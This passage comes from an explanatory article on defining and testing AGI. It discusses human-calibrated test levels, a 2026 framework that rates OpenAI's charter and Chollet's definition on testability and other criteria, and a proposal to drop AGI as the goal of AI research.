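Burden and colleagues also want to calibrate the levels on real people, so that success at each level is ten times rarer than at the one below, as Zhou and colleagues assumed. This works for the lower levels, where a few dozen answers per question may be enough. But only one person in 100,000 should succeed at level 5, so testers would need about 100,000 people to expect one success. A low floor is therefore much easier to check against people than a high one, which helps with a law that doesn't require human-level performance.

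This approach would treat Broad more fairly than a count of operations does, but it would take more work than multiplying two numbers. The four areas also leave out some of what other definitions require, such as memory, so a model that forgot every conversation could pass. Officials would also have to decide whether a model may use tools such as web search during the test.

### Judging the definitions

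Aguilera Briones, a management researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, published *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* in June 2026 to help institutions choose a definition before they judge a system. The framework assesses whether independent evaluators could use a definition to settle a claim of AGI, and rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones keeps the ratings separate because a total would hide the disagreements.

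The framework's ratings below cover OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by capability, and Chollet's definition, which is the closest to a structural definition of those in the framework.

| Criterion | OpenAI's charter | Chollet's learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Can evaluators agree on a test? | Partial. Measuring most human work would be a huge and disputed task | High. The ARC puzzles provide a concrete test |
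| Does it require breadth? | Partial. The evaluator chooses the occupations | High. It requires success at unfamiliar tasks |
| Is its position on autonomy clear? | Partial. It implies a position without stating one | Partial. It doesn't settle whether answering prompts is enough |
| Is the standard of comparison clear? | Partial. Quality, cost and supervision remain open | High. An ordinary person faces the same new puzzle |
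| Does it stay stable over time? | Partial. Nobody has fixed how to update the list of jobs | Partial. Scores on the first two ARC tests are not comparable |

The reason given for the charter's autonomy rating is doubtful, because the charter explicitly requires "highly autonomous systems". A partial rating may still be right, since "highly" is vague. Chollet's high rating for testability applies more to the ARC puzzles than to his formula, which nobody can compute exactly.

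Aguilera Briones does not rate Wang's definition. Under the same rules, it would probably score high on breadth, because Wang requires a system to accept tasks it was not prepared for. It would score low on testability, because Wang counts attempts to adapt, and observers may disagree about whether a system is trying. The framework measures only how well a definition settles public claims, so a low testability score would not show that Wang is wrong about intelligence. Aguilera Briones accepts that someone who wants to forecast progress or prevent harm might weigh the criteria differently.

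As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim could hold under a definition based on performance at selected tasks. It failed under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who also refer to a well-educated adult but require success in every domain. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the result can't be used to judge Astra, but even for newer models, outperforming an adult at many tasks would not establish success in every domain.

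The audit is more useful for the Microsoft contract, because it separates the judge's independence from the quality of the test. The 2025 panel made the judge more independent but did not visibly improve the test. Aguilera Briones adds that OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate when the arrangement stopped suiting them, whereas a country that copies a company's definition into its own rules has no say when the company revises it.

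The framework is still untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and wrote the demonstration, and nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones admits this in the paper and also discloses a professional interest in governments adopting its recommendations.

### Dropping AGI as the goal

In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed a more radical response in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that pursuing AGI makes it harder to set good research goals and to decide who should have a say in them. They want researchers to pursue several specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

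The EU's experience gives their proposal some support. Lawmakers were able to assign duties to providers of general models without defining AGI, because they knew what the duties were for. OpenAI and Microsoft also replaced a disputed milestone with a date and a cap on payments.

But specific goals don't remove every dispute about generality. The Commission still has to decide what "significant generality" means, and a research group that wants to build a broad learner has to decide how to recognise one. The suggested common aim would be even harder to test than AGI, since people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer it only as a fallback, and their case for several goals doesn't depend on it.

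Wang's project could continue under the proposal, because building a system that adapts with too little knowledge and too few resources is already a specific scientific goal. OpenAI would have to rewrite its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
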